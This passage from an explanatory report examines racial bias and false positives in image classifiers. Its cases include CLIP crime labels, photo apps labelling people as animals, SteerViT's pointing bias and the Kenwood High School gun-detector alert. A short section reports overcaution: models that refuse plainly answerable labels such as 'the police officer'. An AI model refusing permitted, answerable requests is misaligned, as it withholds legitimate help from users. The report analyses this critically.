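| ViT-B-16 (small) | 400 million | 89.0% | 84.1% | 62.6% | 41.8% |
| ViT-B-16 (small) | 2.3 billion | 49.5% | 38.5% | 26.9% | 9.6% |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 400 million | 99.5% | 98.1% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| ViT-B-32 (small) | 2.3 billion | 79.6% | 51.0% | 33.3% | 9.6% |
| ViT-L-14 (large) | 400 million | 12.4% | 1.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
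| ViT-L-14 (large) | 2.3 billion | 77.4% | 71.2% | 61.3% | 28.9% |

Black men had the highest rate in every row. More data lowered the rates in both small designs and raised them sharply in the large one. The abstract says the large model's rate for Black men rose "by 65%", but the rise was 65 percentage points, roughly a sixfold increase.

That increase overstates how much the labeling worsened, because in the large model "criminal" mostly replaced "suspicious person". The latter became about 65 points less common for Black men, while "human being" became only about one point more common. The model had already given most of these men an insulting label, and with more data it gave them a harsher one. For white women, however, "human being" became 56 points less common.

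The high rates also depend on the forced choice among eight labels. People rarely caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", so that label may fit these pictures badly for reasons unrelated to bias. OpenAI's CLIP assigned it to only 13.4% of them. In the 2024 paper, Birhane and colleagues concede that a synonym for "human being", or a different sentence around the labels, could easily reverse their results, but say they made the most standard choices throughout and still found the problem hard to avoid. That is a good reason for concern about the models, but it doesn't show how often a product with a sensible label set would call anyone a criminal. In OpenAI's test, which used other photos and labels, crime labels were more common for white people than for Black people.

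It is also doubtful that the amount of data caused the change. The study included only one large design, and differences in how OpenCLIP's developers trained each version may have mattered. LAION's makers also filtered the larger collection less strictly, requiring a similarity of 0.28 between picture and caption instead of 0.30. When Birhane and colleagues sampled the captions, software flagged 0.34% in the larger collection as hateful, targeted or aggressive, compared with 0.30% in the smaller one. The difference is real but seems too small to explain a change of 65 points by itself.

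There is better evidence that the web pictures themselves link some groups with crime. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) used software to label the perceived gender and race of people in about 200 million cut-outs from that collection. Crime-related content was disproportionately common around men and around people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern. How often each gender appeared with particular words in the data predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of model trained on it. That figure does not cover race, which is harder to measure. The software agreed only moderately with human annotators on race, though about as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

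The near absence of ape labels is encouraging, but the Chicago photos are among the easiest photos of people to classify. Zunger cited hidden faces and poor contrast when explaining errors like the one in 2015, and these studio portraits have neither.

### Errors in products

AlgorithmWatch tested image labels in working products, apparently in May 2021. A Berlin lawyer had told the group that his iPhone 8 filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". Kayser-Bril reports that Apple's software labeled both one such picture and a slightly altered copy "People", but only the version with darker-skinned characters was also labeled "Animal".

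Google Vision labeled the same picture "Mammal", which is true of everyone but was demeaning because the lighter-skinned version didn't get the label and Google's image search seemed to use it only for animals. Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at Google, called the result "unacceptable" and said several teams were investigating. Apple did not reply to the group's emails. Kayser-Bril argues that such labels continue centuries of racism and are not a bug that anyone can fix. That history explains why the labels hurt, but *DataComp*'s results suggest that developers can at least make them much rarer.

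Many home security cameras now write a sentence describing what they record. *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, a Wall Street Journal story republished by Hindustan Times in May 2026, reports that they still sometimes mistake people for animals, including bears and turkeys. A woman in Florida got an alert about a brown bear in her yard while she was sweeping in brown sportswear. Ring, which Amazon owns, said that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that it uses customers' feedback to improve them. The story gives no error rates and doesn't mention race, so it shows only that cameras still confuse people with animals.

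### Pointing at "the monkey"

The most direct recent test for racial bias of this kind used SteerViT, a model that marks the part of a picture that best fits a typed phrase, rather than labeling the picture. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) gave it grids of four people and phrases that described none of them. In their strictest version, the people were synthetic and differed only in one attribute, such as race. A fair model would choose each of the four equally often.

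When prompted with "the monkey", SteerViT chose the Black person 12.8 percentage points more often than when prompted with "the dog". It chose the Black person 33 points more often for "the suspicious person" than for "the person". When shown four women and prompted with "the man", it chose the Black woman 75.6% of the time, although it correctly identified the gender of at least 94% of people of each race when they were shown one at a time.

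The effects were smaller on ordinary photographs. In 1,026 pictures that included a Black person and someone of another race, non-human words led SteerViT to point to the Black person only 2.3 percentage points more often than "the dog" did. SteerViT had to point somewhere, so the test doesn't show that it would label anyone a monkey if "person" were also an option.

Azizi and colleagues also found that SteerViT chose the Black person 9.2 points more often for crime words than for occupations, even though "criminal" and "thief" never appear in the captions used to train it to point. Removing offensive words from those captions would therefore not have prevented the bias. Four other models, including Meta's SAM 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, showed no such effect for crime words and much weaker racial effects overall.

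Chat-style models can also mistake people for animals. In a master's thesis, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, Mithila (2026) rotated a portrait of an elderly man and asked Google's Gemma-3 to describe it. The model described him as an animal in at least one rotated version. A test on one photo can't show how often this happens or to whom, but sideways pictures are fairly common on phones.

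### Fewer mistakes or fewer answers

A product that never calls anyone a gorilla may have an accurate model or an effective filter. If the model would give an insulting label to a share e of photos, and the product withholds a share r of those labels, users see

v = e(1 − r)

Users see the mistake in one in a million photos if the model makes it that rarely and has no filter, or if the model makes it once in 1,000 photos and a filter stops 99.9% of the wrong labels. Google's block on "gorilla" stops that label every time, so users never see that mistake, however often the model makes it.

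The two products differ when an insult comes up that the filter's makers didn't anticipate, as Azizi and colleagues' repair for SteerViT illustrates. They added a "none of these" answer and trained the model to give it for a list of words that no picture can confirm or rule out, such as "criminal". At the usual threshold, the model then refused 99.8% of the sensitive words from training, but only 62% of sensitive words it had not seen.

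The repair also reduced the underlying bias. Azizi and colleagues trained the model to respond the same way when only a person's race or gender changed, and the gap between "the monkey" and "the dog" fell from 12.8 points to zero. When the model had this training but no option to refuse, the gap fell past zero to −4.7 points.

Refusing too much is also a failure. When SAM 3 and Qwen2.5-VL refused words like "criminal", they also refused plainly visible roles such as "the police officer". But Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered that there were none when asked to find "the man" among four women, and a test that counted this as a refusal would understate the model's ability.

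A refusal is a good answer for some labels but not others. *FairLens* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both pictures and text, requires them to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. That standard suits "criminal", since a portrait can't show whether someone has committed a crime, but it is a poor one for "gorilla", because a photo of a person usually contains plenty of evidence that it shows a person. If a model declines to say so, its refusal may conceal the same kind of error that Google's model made in 2015.

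These tests don't cover the leading commercial models of late 2026, such as the Gemini models that now answer questions in Google Photos. Testing those models only on photos of people would measure v but not e. Adding photos of real gorillas would help separate the two. If a system never mislabels the people and readily names the gorillas, it probably has a low error rate. If it never mislabels the people but won't name the gorillas either, it is probably relying on a filter.

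## Gun detectors that reported harmless objects

Some American schools use software to detect guns in security camera footage. The software is a classifier, like the software that sorts photos into albums, but it sends its labels to security staff and sometimes to the police. A false positive can therefore lead officers to point guns at a student, as happened in October 2025 at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

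### The alert at Kenwood High School

The school system introduced its detector, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, in 2023 and was using it in every school by spring 2024. The software searches camera images for people and the objects around them, and sends an alert if something looks enough like a gun. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained staff in the central safety office validate or cancel each alert, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and others also receive the alerts, but only for information.

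On October 20, 16-year-old Taki Allen and three friends were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice. Allen had a bag of Doritos. The times below come mostly from the school system, and other details from the students' later lawsuit, as described in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, and from a state inspector general's report covered by The Baltimore Banner.

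- 7:04 p.m.: The software flags Allen with a confidence score of 90%. Omnilert's own reviewers look at the image and approve the alert, which goes to five people in the school system and ten in the county police.
- 7:05 to 7:06: Two school safety officials and a police sergeant see that the object is a bag of chips and cancel the alert. The recipients get a cancellation notice.
- 7:17: The principal, Kate Smith, reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school and sends a screenshot. Because it is after school hours, that officer calls the local precinct.
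- 7:21: The police dispatch officers.
- 7:23: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

At least six police cars came, and many of the officers had their guns out. They made the four teenagers, who are all Black, kneel, then handcuffed them and searched them and their belongings. One officer reportedly told the teenagers that "AI is not the best".

Smith told the inspector general's investigators that the cancellation went unnoticed until the police had cleared the school grounds. The alert had arrived as a text message with a link to a video, which Smith paused to enlarge the picture. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation message. The students who sued allege instead that Smith overrode the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. Better software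 and training might have prevented the call if Smith missed the message, but if Smith saw it and called anyway, the problem was that a principal could restart a response that the safety office had stopped.

Some information also got lost on the way to the police. Smith's message said the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarizes an Ars Technica report. Six minutes later, officers were responding to a report of a person with a weapon. The lawsuit says they had the picture of Allen but didn't look at it before drawing their guns.

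### "Operated as designed"

Omnilert said the image closely resembled a gun and that its system had "operated as designed", because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said the program had done what it was supposed to do, as CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reported.

This reasonably describes software built to flag anything that might be a gun, but Omnilert has also advertised that its product can tell guns from phones, hand tools and other ordinary objects, according to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*. By that standard the software made a mistake. The defense also covers only the detector, which the school system had bought as part of an arrangement that included reviewers, principals and police. That arrangement failed, since armed officers went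 to a student whom three officials had already found to be harmless.

It is still unclear what made the software react. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image, but declined to share it, citing the company's privacy policy. Allen said the image, which police showed him, "looked like a bag of chips", according to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County schools to retrain staff after AI gun-detection system flub*. The inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand, along with an unidentified item extending slightly beyond his fingers, had triggered the alert. Both explanations could be true. If most people in a detector's training pictures hold guns in a similar way, the detector may learn the pose as well as the object.

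In a November 2025 report, the inspector general recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had already retrained administrators and its police partners. The investigators couldn't confirm an earlier claim that principals had received training before the system went live, because nobody gave them attendance records.

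On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the school board, the principal and the police, among others. They want damages and a court order to stop the schools from using Omnilert until training and procedures improve, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*. No court has ruled on their claims. Omnilert replied that what the students went through "should not have happened" and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The school system declined to comment on the suit to WMAR-2 News, but told TMZ that it still uses Omnilert in all its schools (*Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

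### Did skin color play a part?

Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, thinks race played a part. The inspector general found no bias, and explained that the software focuses on a moving object and doesn't consider race or gender. That explanation doesn't settle the question, because the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited was racially biased even though it didn't use race. Testing a gun detector for bias would require comparing the number of false alerts for people of each skin tone with how often those people pass the cameras. Neither Omnilert nor the school system appears to have published such a count. ZeroEyes, a competitor, similarly argues in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) that its product carries no risk of racial bias because it doesn't use facial recognition.

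The best-known evidence that skin tone can affect a "gun" label comes from Google Vision's labelling of thermometers. In April 2020, AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reported two comparisons. In the first, the service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned person holding a hand-held thermometer "gun" and a similar picture of a light-skinned person "electronic device". In the second, it labelled a thermometer in a dark-skinned hand "gun", but "monocular" when testers put a salmon-colored overlay on the hand.

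The second comparison is more informative, because everything outside the hand stayed the same. But two pairs of images can't show how often the error happens or whether it happens more often with dark skin. Agathe Balayn, then a doctoral student at Delft University of Technology, tried several other images and thought the error might be an inaccuracy without a statistical bias. Google apologized and said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms across a range of skin tones, with "no evidence of systemic bias", but it published no figures.

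Within three days, the service no longer returned "gun" for the picture of the hand. Google said it had adjusted the confidence scores, and Kayser-Bril later described the change as showing the label only when the software's confidence is very high. This was a sensible repair for a labelling service, where a missing "gun" label usually does little harm, but the same change to a gun detector in a school could cause it to miss a real gun.

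### Why nearly all alerts are false

Even a very accurate gun detector will produce mostly false alerts, because guns are rare in schools. Suppose a school system has 7,000 cameras, each of which gives one false alert every 1,000 days, and one gun a year is visible to a camera. The number of cameras comes from the school system's own statement, and the other figures are hypothetical. On any given day, 99.9% of the cameras give no false alert, but the system as a whole produces seven, or 2,555 a year. If the software detects the gun, one alert in 2,556 is real.

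In general, the share of alerts that are real is

dG / (dG + F)

where G is the number of visible guns a year, d is the share of them that the software flags and F is the number of false alerts a year. Raising the confidence threshold lowers F, but it usually lowers d as well. The next table shows how this might work, again with invented error rates:

| Threshold | False alerts per camera | False alerts a year | Visible guns flagged | Real alerts |
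|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | one every 1,000 days | 2,555 | 100% | 1 in 2,556 |
| medium | one every 10,000 days | 256 | 90% | 1 in 285 |
| high | one every 100,000 days | 26 | 60% | 1 in 44 |

At the high threshold, the software misses two visible guns every five years, and 43 of every 44 alerts are still false. Raising the threshold from low to medium prevents about 2,300 false alerts a year, but the software then misses one more gun every ten years. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious each mistake is, and a false alert is far more serious if it brings armed police than if someone glances at a screen and cancels it.

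The actual numbers seem to be of the same order as the table's first row. The inspector general found that staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic describes the rest as false positives, which may be slightly too strong, since a toy gun or a police officer's own pistol could reasonably trigger an alert that needs no police response. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county has 12 false positives a day. That is one per camera every 583 days if there are 7,000 cameras, or every 792 days if there are 9,500, as the inspector general counted.

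These figures also make the 90% confidence score at Kenwood look doubtful. Suppose half the test images used to calibrate the score showed guns, but only one in 1,000 of the suspicious images the software scores in schools does. The correction for label frequency that Autor and colleagues describe would then change the odds from 9 to 1 in favor of a gun to 111 to 1 against. Omnilert may already correct for this, but a principal who sees "90%" on a phone can't tell whether it does.

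### Whether human review worked

At Kenwood, Omnilert's reviewers approved an alert for a picture of a bag of chips. Safety office officials, who reviewed it second, recognized the bag and canceled the alert within two minutes, but the cancellation didn't bind anyone who had already received the alert. The inspector general warned that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

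Sending every alert to many people makes such failures more likely. With 2,555 false alerts a year and 15 recipients for each, there are about 38,000 chances a year for someone to miss a cancellation and call the police. If this happens once in 10,000 times, the police will get about four mistaken calls a year. Sending the alerts to five people would reduce that to about one. The recommendation to review the number of recipients may therefore matter more than the extra training, which is meant to make each person's mistakes rarer.

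Human review failed more simply in December 2025 at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, where ZeroEyes' software flagged a student carrying a clarinet in a hallway. The company's analysts, who check each image before the company alerts a school or the police, confirmed the threat. The school went into lockdown and police rushed there. People reviewed the images both here and at Kenwood, although Wilkins argues in *AI Sends School Into Lockdown* that a human in the loop could easily have prevented both alarms.

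ZeroEyes defended its analysts. Its co-founder Sam Alaimo said the student appeared to be aiming the clarinet at a door and strongly resembled "a shooter about to do something bad", according to a news story in the AI Incident Database. The principal also asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. If the picture was that convincing, it shows a limit of this kind of review. The analysts see only images the software has flagged, and some of the false alerts will fool people too. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of 2,555 false alerts a year, they would send police to a school about 26 times.

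Kenwood's correct cancellation also does not prove that the reviewers there are good at spotting guns. Fewer than 1% of alerts need the police, so a reviewer who canceled every alert without looking would be right more than 99% of the time.

### Is speed worth the false alerts?

Vendors argue that missing a gun, which Omnilert calls "the worst possible outcome", is much worse than checking a harmless object. Alaimo told Fortune (2024) that the aim is to find a gun before anyone fires it or before it reaches the door. This is a strong argument for a low threshold as long as reviewers catch the false alerts. Seven a day might take a few staff a few minutes each. The argument is much weaker for false alerts that get past the reviewers, because students then suffer the consequences.

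A fast alert helps more the earlier the gun comes into a camera's view. If someone carries a rifle across a parking lot, a school may have time to lock its doors. In the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, the attacker fired ten shots within 17 seconds, according to Undark. Vendors claim to go from image to dispatch in under five seconds, but the review at Kenwood took between one and two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's call. At that pace, even if a camera had detected the gun when the Nashville attacker drew it, the alert would have come too late to stop the shooting.

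Antioch's Omnilert software gave no alert. The company says the gun never came into view of a camera running the software. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a student grazed by a bullet is suing the company. The suit cites advertising that promised "unparalleled reliability" and detection before anyone fires a shot. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped, because it makes a difference only once a gun is in view. The system works only if a camera captures the gun in time, the software flags it and the reviewers confirm it. If the chances of these steps succeeding were 50%, 90% and 95%, the system would catch 43% of guns.

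David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, objects that he has never seen one "where there was a lack of notification". That is a good reason to doubt that schools need another alarm once shooting starts. Detectors could still help by spotting a gun several minutes earlier, but there is little public evidence that they do. ZeroEyes says it has identified more than 1,000 guns, but doesn't separate real ones from fakes or say how many it missed. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that officials in the Florida district, which pays $250,000 for the service, wouldn't say whether it had ever stopped a threat. In Baltimore County, the schools and police showed a county councilman examples in which Omnilert had apparently helped prevent "bad outcomes", but their public statement gives no details.

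Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has studied these systems, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real use. Maryland is conducting a two-year study of how to detect weapons in its middle and high schools. The study's published reports will omit information about individual schools and school systems, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025), so they are unlikely to show how many guns Baltimore County's cameras have found or missed.

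## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A gun detector and a photo album do very different jobs, but their errors share some causes. The table lists what seems to have gone wrong in each of the seven cases and how strong the evidence is.

| Case | What went wrong | How well established | Who found it | Whom it harmed | What the makers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | cost of mistakes, perhaps a data gap | poorly: insiders disagree, no published analysis | a user | two Black friends, and Black people as a group | apologized, blocked the label |
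| Face analysis | data gap, in training and in tests | fairly well, though the training data is secret | outside researchers | mostly darker-skinned women | released more accurate versions |
| Comment filters | data gap, proxy label | well, by experiment | journalists, Jigsaw's researchers | people writing about their identity, speakers of African American English | added harmless examples |
| ImageNet | label set | well: outsiders could read the labels | its makers, two critics | people in the pictures, people who got the labels | removed about 600,000 pictures |
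| Hospital models | proxy label | very well for spending, well for asthma | researchers with patient records | sick Black patients; nobody in the asthma case | tried a better label; kept the riskiest models away from patients |
| CLIP and similar models | label set, web data | partly: the missing "child" label explains some errors, but not the racial gap | OpenAI, outside researchers | nobody known, since these were tests | published the results |
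| Gun detectors | threshold, use of the output | partly: the sequence of events is fairly clear, the software's error is not | school staff, police | students, above all four Black teenagers | defended the software; the schools retrained staff |

The Google Photos error is the most famous of these cases, but its cause is among the least certain. Causes are clearest where researchers could examine the labels or records. Obermeyer and colleagues could also change the label the hospital algorithm was trained to predict while keeping the training method the same, so their audit provides better evidence about causes than the Google Photos case does.

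Jigsaw, the ImageNet team and OpenAI found at least some of their own problems and published research on them. In the other cases, users, customers or outside researchers usually found the error. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents in those filings. The filings only have to cover what matters to investors, so some companies may have admitted errors elsewhere, as Google did on Twitter.

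### Three common explanations

The most familiar explanation is biased training data. It has the best support for comment filters, because Dixon and colleagues tested it against a control. For face analysis, the evidence is less direct but still good. For Google Photos, Zunger and the former employees who spoke to The New York Times gave different accounts of the data.

"Biased data" can mean missing examples or wrong labels, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. Adding more examples doesn't correct wrong labels. The comment filters had both problems.

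The second explanation, that the software had the wrong target, accounts for both hospital models and the raters' part in the comment filters' errors. It also accounts for much of the ImageNet case, where the target was something no photo can show. It may partly explain the gun alerts too, since a school wants to know whether someone is dangerous, but the detector looks for objects shaped like guns.

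The third explanation is that the data doesn't contain the social meaning of a mistake. This explains why a mistake can be serious even when it is rare, but not why it happens. Face++ misclassified a third of darker-skinned women in a test, whereas Google's scandal began with one user's album. Margaret Mitchell called such an error "the poisoned needle in a haystack", because a product with billions of users will eventually produce even a one-in-a-billion mistake.

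### Four kinds of harm from image tags

Katzman and colleagues describe more precisely what an image tag can do to a social group. They distinguish four types of representational harm:

- Demeaning a group means suggesting that its members deserve less respect. "Gorilla" on a photo of Black people is their main example. Another is "costume" on a picture of a religious group's wedding clothes.
- Stereotyping means repeating an over-general belief about a group, for instance by tagging female doctors "nurse".
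- Erasing means failing to recognize a group or the things tied to its identity. A tagger does this if it leaves the tag "person" off people in hijabs, or if its label set has Christian objects but no menorah.
- Reifying means treating a social group as natural, fixed and visible. A program that sorts every face into "male" or "female" does this.

The last type doesn't depend on any mistake. Microsoft and IBM made their gender classifiers more accurate for darker-skinned women, which reduced one harm but left this one in place. A company could remove it by no longer offering the labels, but Katzman and colleagues warn that removing tags can erase people. Blocking "gorilla" avoids a demeaning error without erasing anyone, but blocking "menorah" because the software sometimes gets it wrong would make Jewish life harder to find in a photo collection.

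Whether it is better to drop a risky tag depends on who uses the tags. A social media company might drop it, but a developer whose software describes pictures to blind people might decide that leaving a group out is worse than an occasional wrong tag. Google's block is therefore a poor model for labels that people use to describe themselves.

The four types of harm concern the standing of groups, and they leave out the main harm in two of the seven cases. A patient who misses out on extra care loses a resource, and Taki Allen had police guns pointed at him. Katzman and colleagues expected computer vision to cause fewer harms like the patient's because people don't typically use it to hand out opportunities or resources. This fairly describes photo apps, but police and schools now act on the output of such software.

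### Whether the systems work at all

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that debates about ethical AI often skip the simpler question of whether the product works. They started with a public list of more than 800 cases and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed and caused harm. They sorted the failures into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) later reprinted this taxonomy in its discussion of general-purpose AI.

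The question matters because a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms. Raji and colleagues complain that audits of hiring software check whether it selects enough people from each protected group but rarely whether its predictions are valid. Similarly, a classifier that applied ImageNet's "kleptomaniac" label to Black and white people equally often would be no better at detecting thieves. Raji and colleagues count guessing criminality from a face as conceptually impossible, so their argument seems right for labels of this kind.

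Some makers promise more than they have shown. After a civil liberties group used Amazon's face recognition software to match 28 members of Congress to mugshots, Amazon said that police should use it only with a confidence threshold of 95% or 99%. According to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the software with thresholds of 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer said it didn't know it needed to change the setting. Omnilert's advertising is also hard to check, because there are still no public figures for how many real guns its detector finds or misses.

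The argument is weaker for the care-management algorithm. Raji and colleagues called it premature to worry about AI with misspecified objectives, because the worry presumes that the industry can build systems that carry out whatever objective it sets. This algorithm is a counterexample, since it predicted costs very well, as it was built to do, and still did harm. Better engineering would only have improved those predictions. Software that overlooks sick people could also be said not to work, but then "doesn't work" covers both bad engineering and a bad target, and a hospital has to know which of the two it is dealing with.

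Google Photos fits the argument badly for a different reason. The app was useful to most people, and its worst mistake may have been extremely rare. The question was whether to ship a useful product that had a small chance of terribly insulting someone. Raji and colleagues reserve that kind of weighing of harms and benefits for products that work.

The collection also can't show what share of AI products fail, because it includes only failures. It supports the claim that many deployed systems don't work, but not the claim that most don't.

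### Specification, robustness or deployment

The cases also differ in what would have been enough to fix them: a change in what the makers asked the classifier to do (specification), better handling of unfamiliar inputs (robustness), or a change in how people used the output (deployment).

ImageNet's labels for people's character and both hospital models are specification failures. The police response at Kenwood is mainly a deployment failure, because school officials had already canceled the alert. None of the seven cases is clearly just a robustness failure. Face analysis comes close if a shortage of training photos counts as a robustness problem, as it does in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. But the products failed on clear official portraits, which are ordinary inputs, and the products' makers had chosen both the data and the tests.

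The AI Incident Database, a public list of reported harms, sorts some of these cases differently. Its entry on Google Photos, *Images of Black People Labeled as Gorillas*, gives the nature of the problem as "Specification". That fits if Google's mistake was to treat all errors as equal. Robustness fits better if the software simply missed two faces in a dark concert hall, but nobody outside Google can tell which happened. The entry on Perspective, *High-Toxicity Assessed on Text Involving Women and Minority Groups*, lists both specification and robustness, which seems fair. In the Kenwood entry, *Alleged False Positive by Omnilert AI Gun Detection System Prompts Police Search*, software assigned the label "Lack of capability or robustness", which describes the mistake about the chips but not the events that brought armed police.

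The maker is responsible for a bad specification but shares responsibility with the customer for a bad deployment, so companies have a reason to describe a failure as bad deployment. UnitedHealth did so when defending its cost model. The evidence suggests the specification was at fault, because a new label removed most of the racial gap without any change in how hospitals used the scores.

The cause of another hospital product's failure is harder to settle. Epic Systems, whose software more than half of US hospitals use, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that University of Michigan researchers found the model sorted patients correctly by risk only 63% of the time, far worse than Epic's information sheet indicated. The AI Incident Database files this under lack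 of capability or robustness. Raji and colleagues call it an implementation failure and suspect too little testing before release. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report in *From Incidents to Insights* that Epic's spokesperson said customers could tailor the model to their own practice, which makes it sound like a deployment problem. All three descriptions could be partly true, since a model that hospitals must adjust needs testing at each one.

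### What a list of incidents leaves out

Neither the seven cases nor the public databases are a random sample of classifier errors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps between a harm and its entry in a database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognize that AI played a part, record the harm and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

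Differences at each step compound. Suppose two kinds of harm are equally common. If cases of the first kind get through each of six steps 90% of the time, 53% of them reach the database. If cases of the second kind get through each step half the time, fewer than 2% do. The first kind would then look 34 times as common as the second in the database.

According to Mengesha and colleagues, sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries are most likely to be included, and slow, widely spread harms are least likely. An insulting album is easy to notice and photograph, but a patient whom the care-management algorithm ranked too low could not know it, because detecting the error required comparing the scores and illnesses of thousands of patients. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, likewise warns that its method favors alarming events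 and probably undercounts harms that build up slowly.

Databases also miss errors that companies catch before release. Google's Nest camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and the public learned of it years later only because a former employee told The New York Times. The public record could make developers look more careless than they are if other companies have quietly fixed similar errors, or more careful if they have released such errors and nobody has noticed.

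Even a complete list would not give error rates. The number of recorded incidents, N, is roughly

N = E × h × r

where E is how often people use the systems, h is the number of harms per use and r is the share of harms that reach the database. If use triples and the recorded share doubles, the count rises sixfold although the systems are no more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues therefore estimate the trends in harm and use separately, and recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range is too wide.

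The counts also depend on what a database treats as one incident. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote their paper, the AI Incident Database had 1,460 incidents, while a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, had 9,218. The two probably draw on much the same news. The OECD's software groups articles about an event only if they appear within four days of each other, so it may count a later article as a new event. The OECD's *Google and Apple AI Photo Apps Fail to Address Racial Bias* (2023) is dated May 2023, when The New York Times ran its test, although it is largely about the 2015 error. The AI Incident Database's entry on that error gives two dates, June 3 and June 29, 2015, but Alciné posted his screenshot on June 28.

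One entry in the AI Incident Database can also represent many harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases, and 12 for 2025, covering an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Three of the 12 were composite accounts rather than reports of a single event. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), who include editors of the database, acknowledge that a widely used system can fail many people in the same way. They suggest grouping such repeats as variants of one incident.

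The number of news reports attached to an entry isn't a good measure of importance either. The Google Photos entry has 23, the Perspective entry eight and the Kenwood entry three. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), the paper that introduced the database, expected incidents with more reports to be more damaging or more sensational. But Richards and colleagues later examined 962 incidents and found that the number of reports often depended on how long one volunteer kept searching. By 2026, 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of all submissions.

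News reports rarely explain what went wrong inside a system, and companies seldom do either. Richards and colleagues found that only about 3% of 163 reports that editors had tagged as official responses met the database's own definition of one. Those few promised improvement without saying what the company had learned. New laws may not give the public much more information. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to publish them.

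A database can still show that a type of failure happens, and sometimes how. To learn how often it happens, researchers also need to know how many times the system ran without causing harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting this data from the organizations that use the software, including their records of errors that staff caught in time. Such records can add a lot to what a database contains. The AI Incident Database links the Kenwood alert in Baltimore County to just one other, at Parkville High School the following month, but the state inspector general found that the county's staff had received thousands of alerts.

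## Tests that could catch such errors before release

Google has caught at least one mistake like the "Gorillas" album in time. Its Nest camera, which used AI to tell familiar people on a property from strangers, mistook some Black people for animals. The New York Times reports that Google rushed to fix the problem before customers had access to the product.

The newspaper's story relied on one unnamed person and gave no details of the test, the number of errors or the repair. Google may have retrained the software or only blocked a label. Even so, the Nest case is direct evidence that internal testing can stop such insults from reaching the public. Former employees blamed Google for asking too few of its staff to try the Google Photos feature. The number of testers needed to catch that mistake would have depended on how rare it was.

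### How many photos a test needs

Suppose a classifier makes a particular mistake in a share p of photos. If the photos are independent of each other, the chance that it gets through n of them without the mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no mistakes can rule out, with 95% confidence, every error rate that would make such a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

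(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

This is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Photos tested without a mistake | Highest plausible error rate | Mistakes in a billion photos at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

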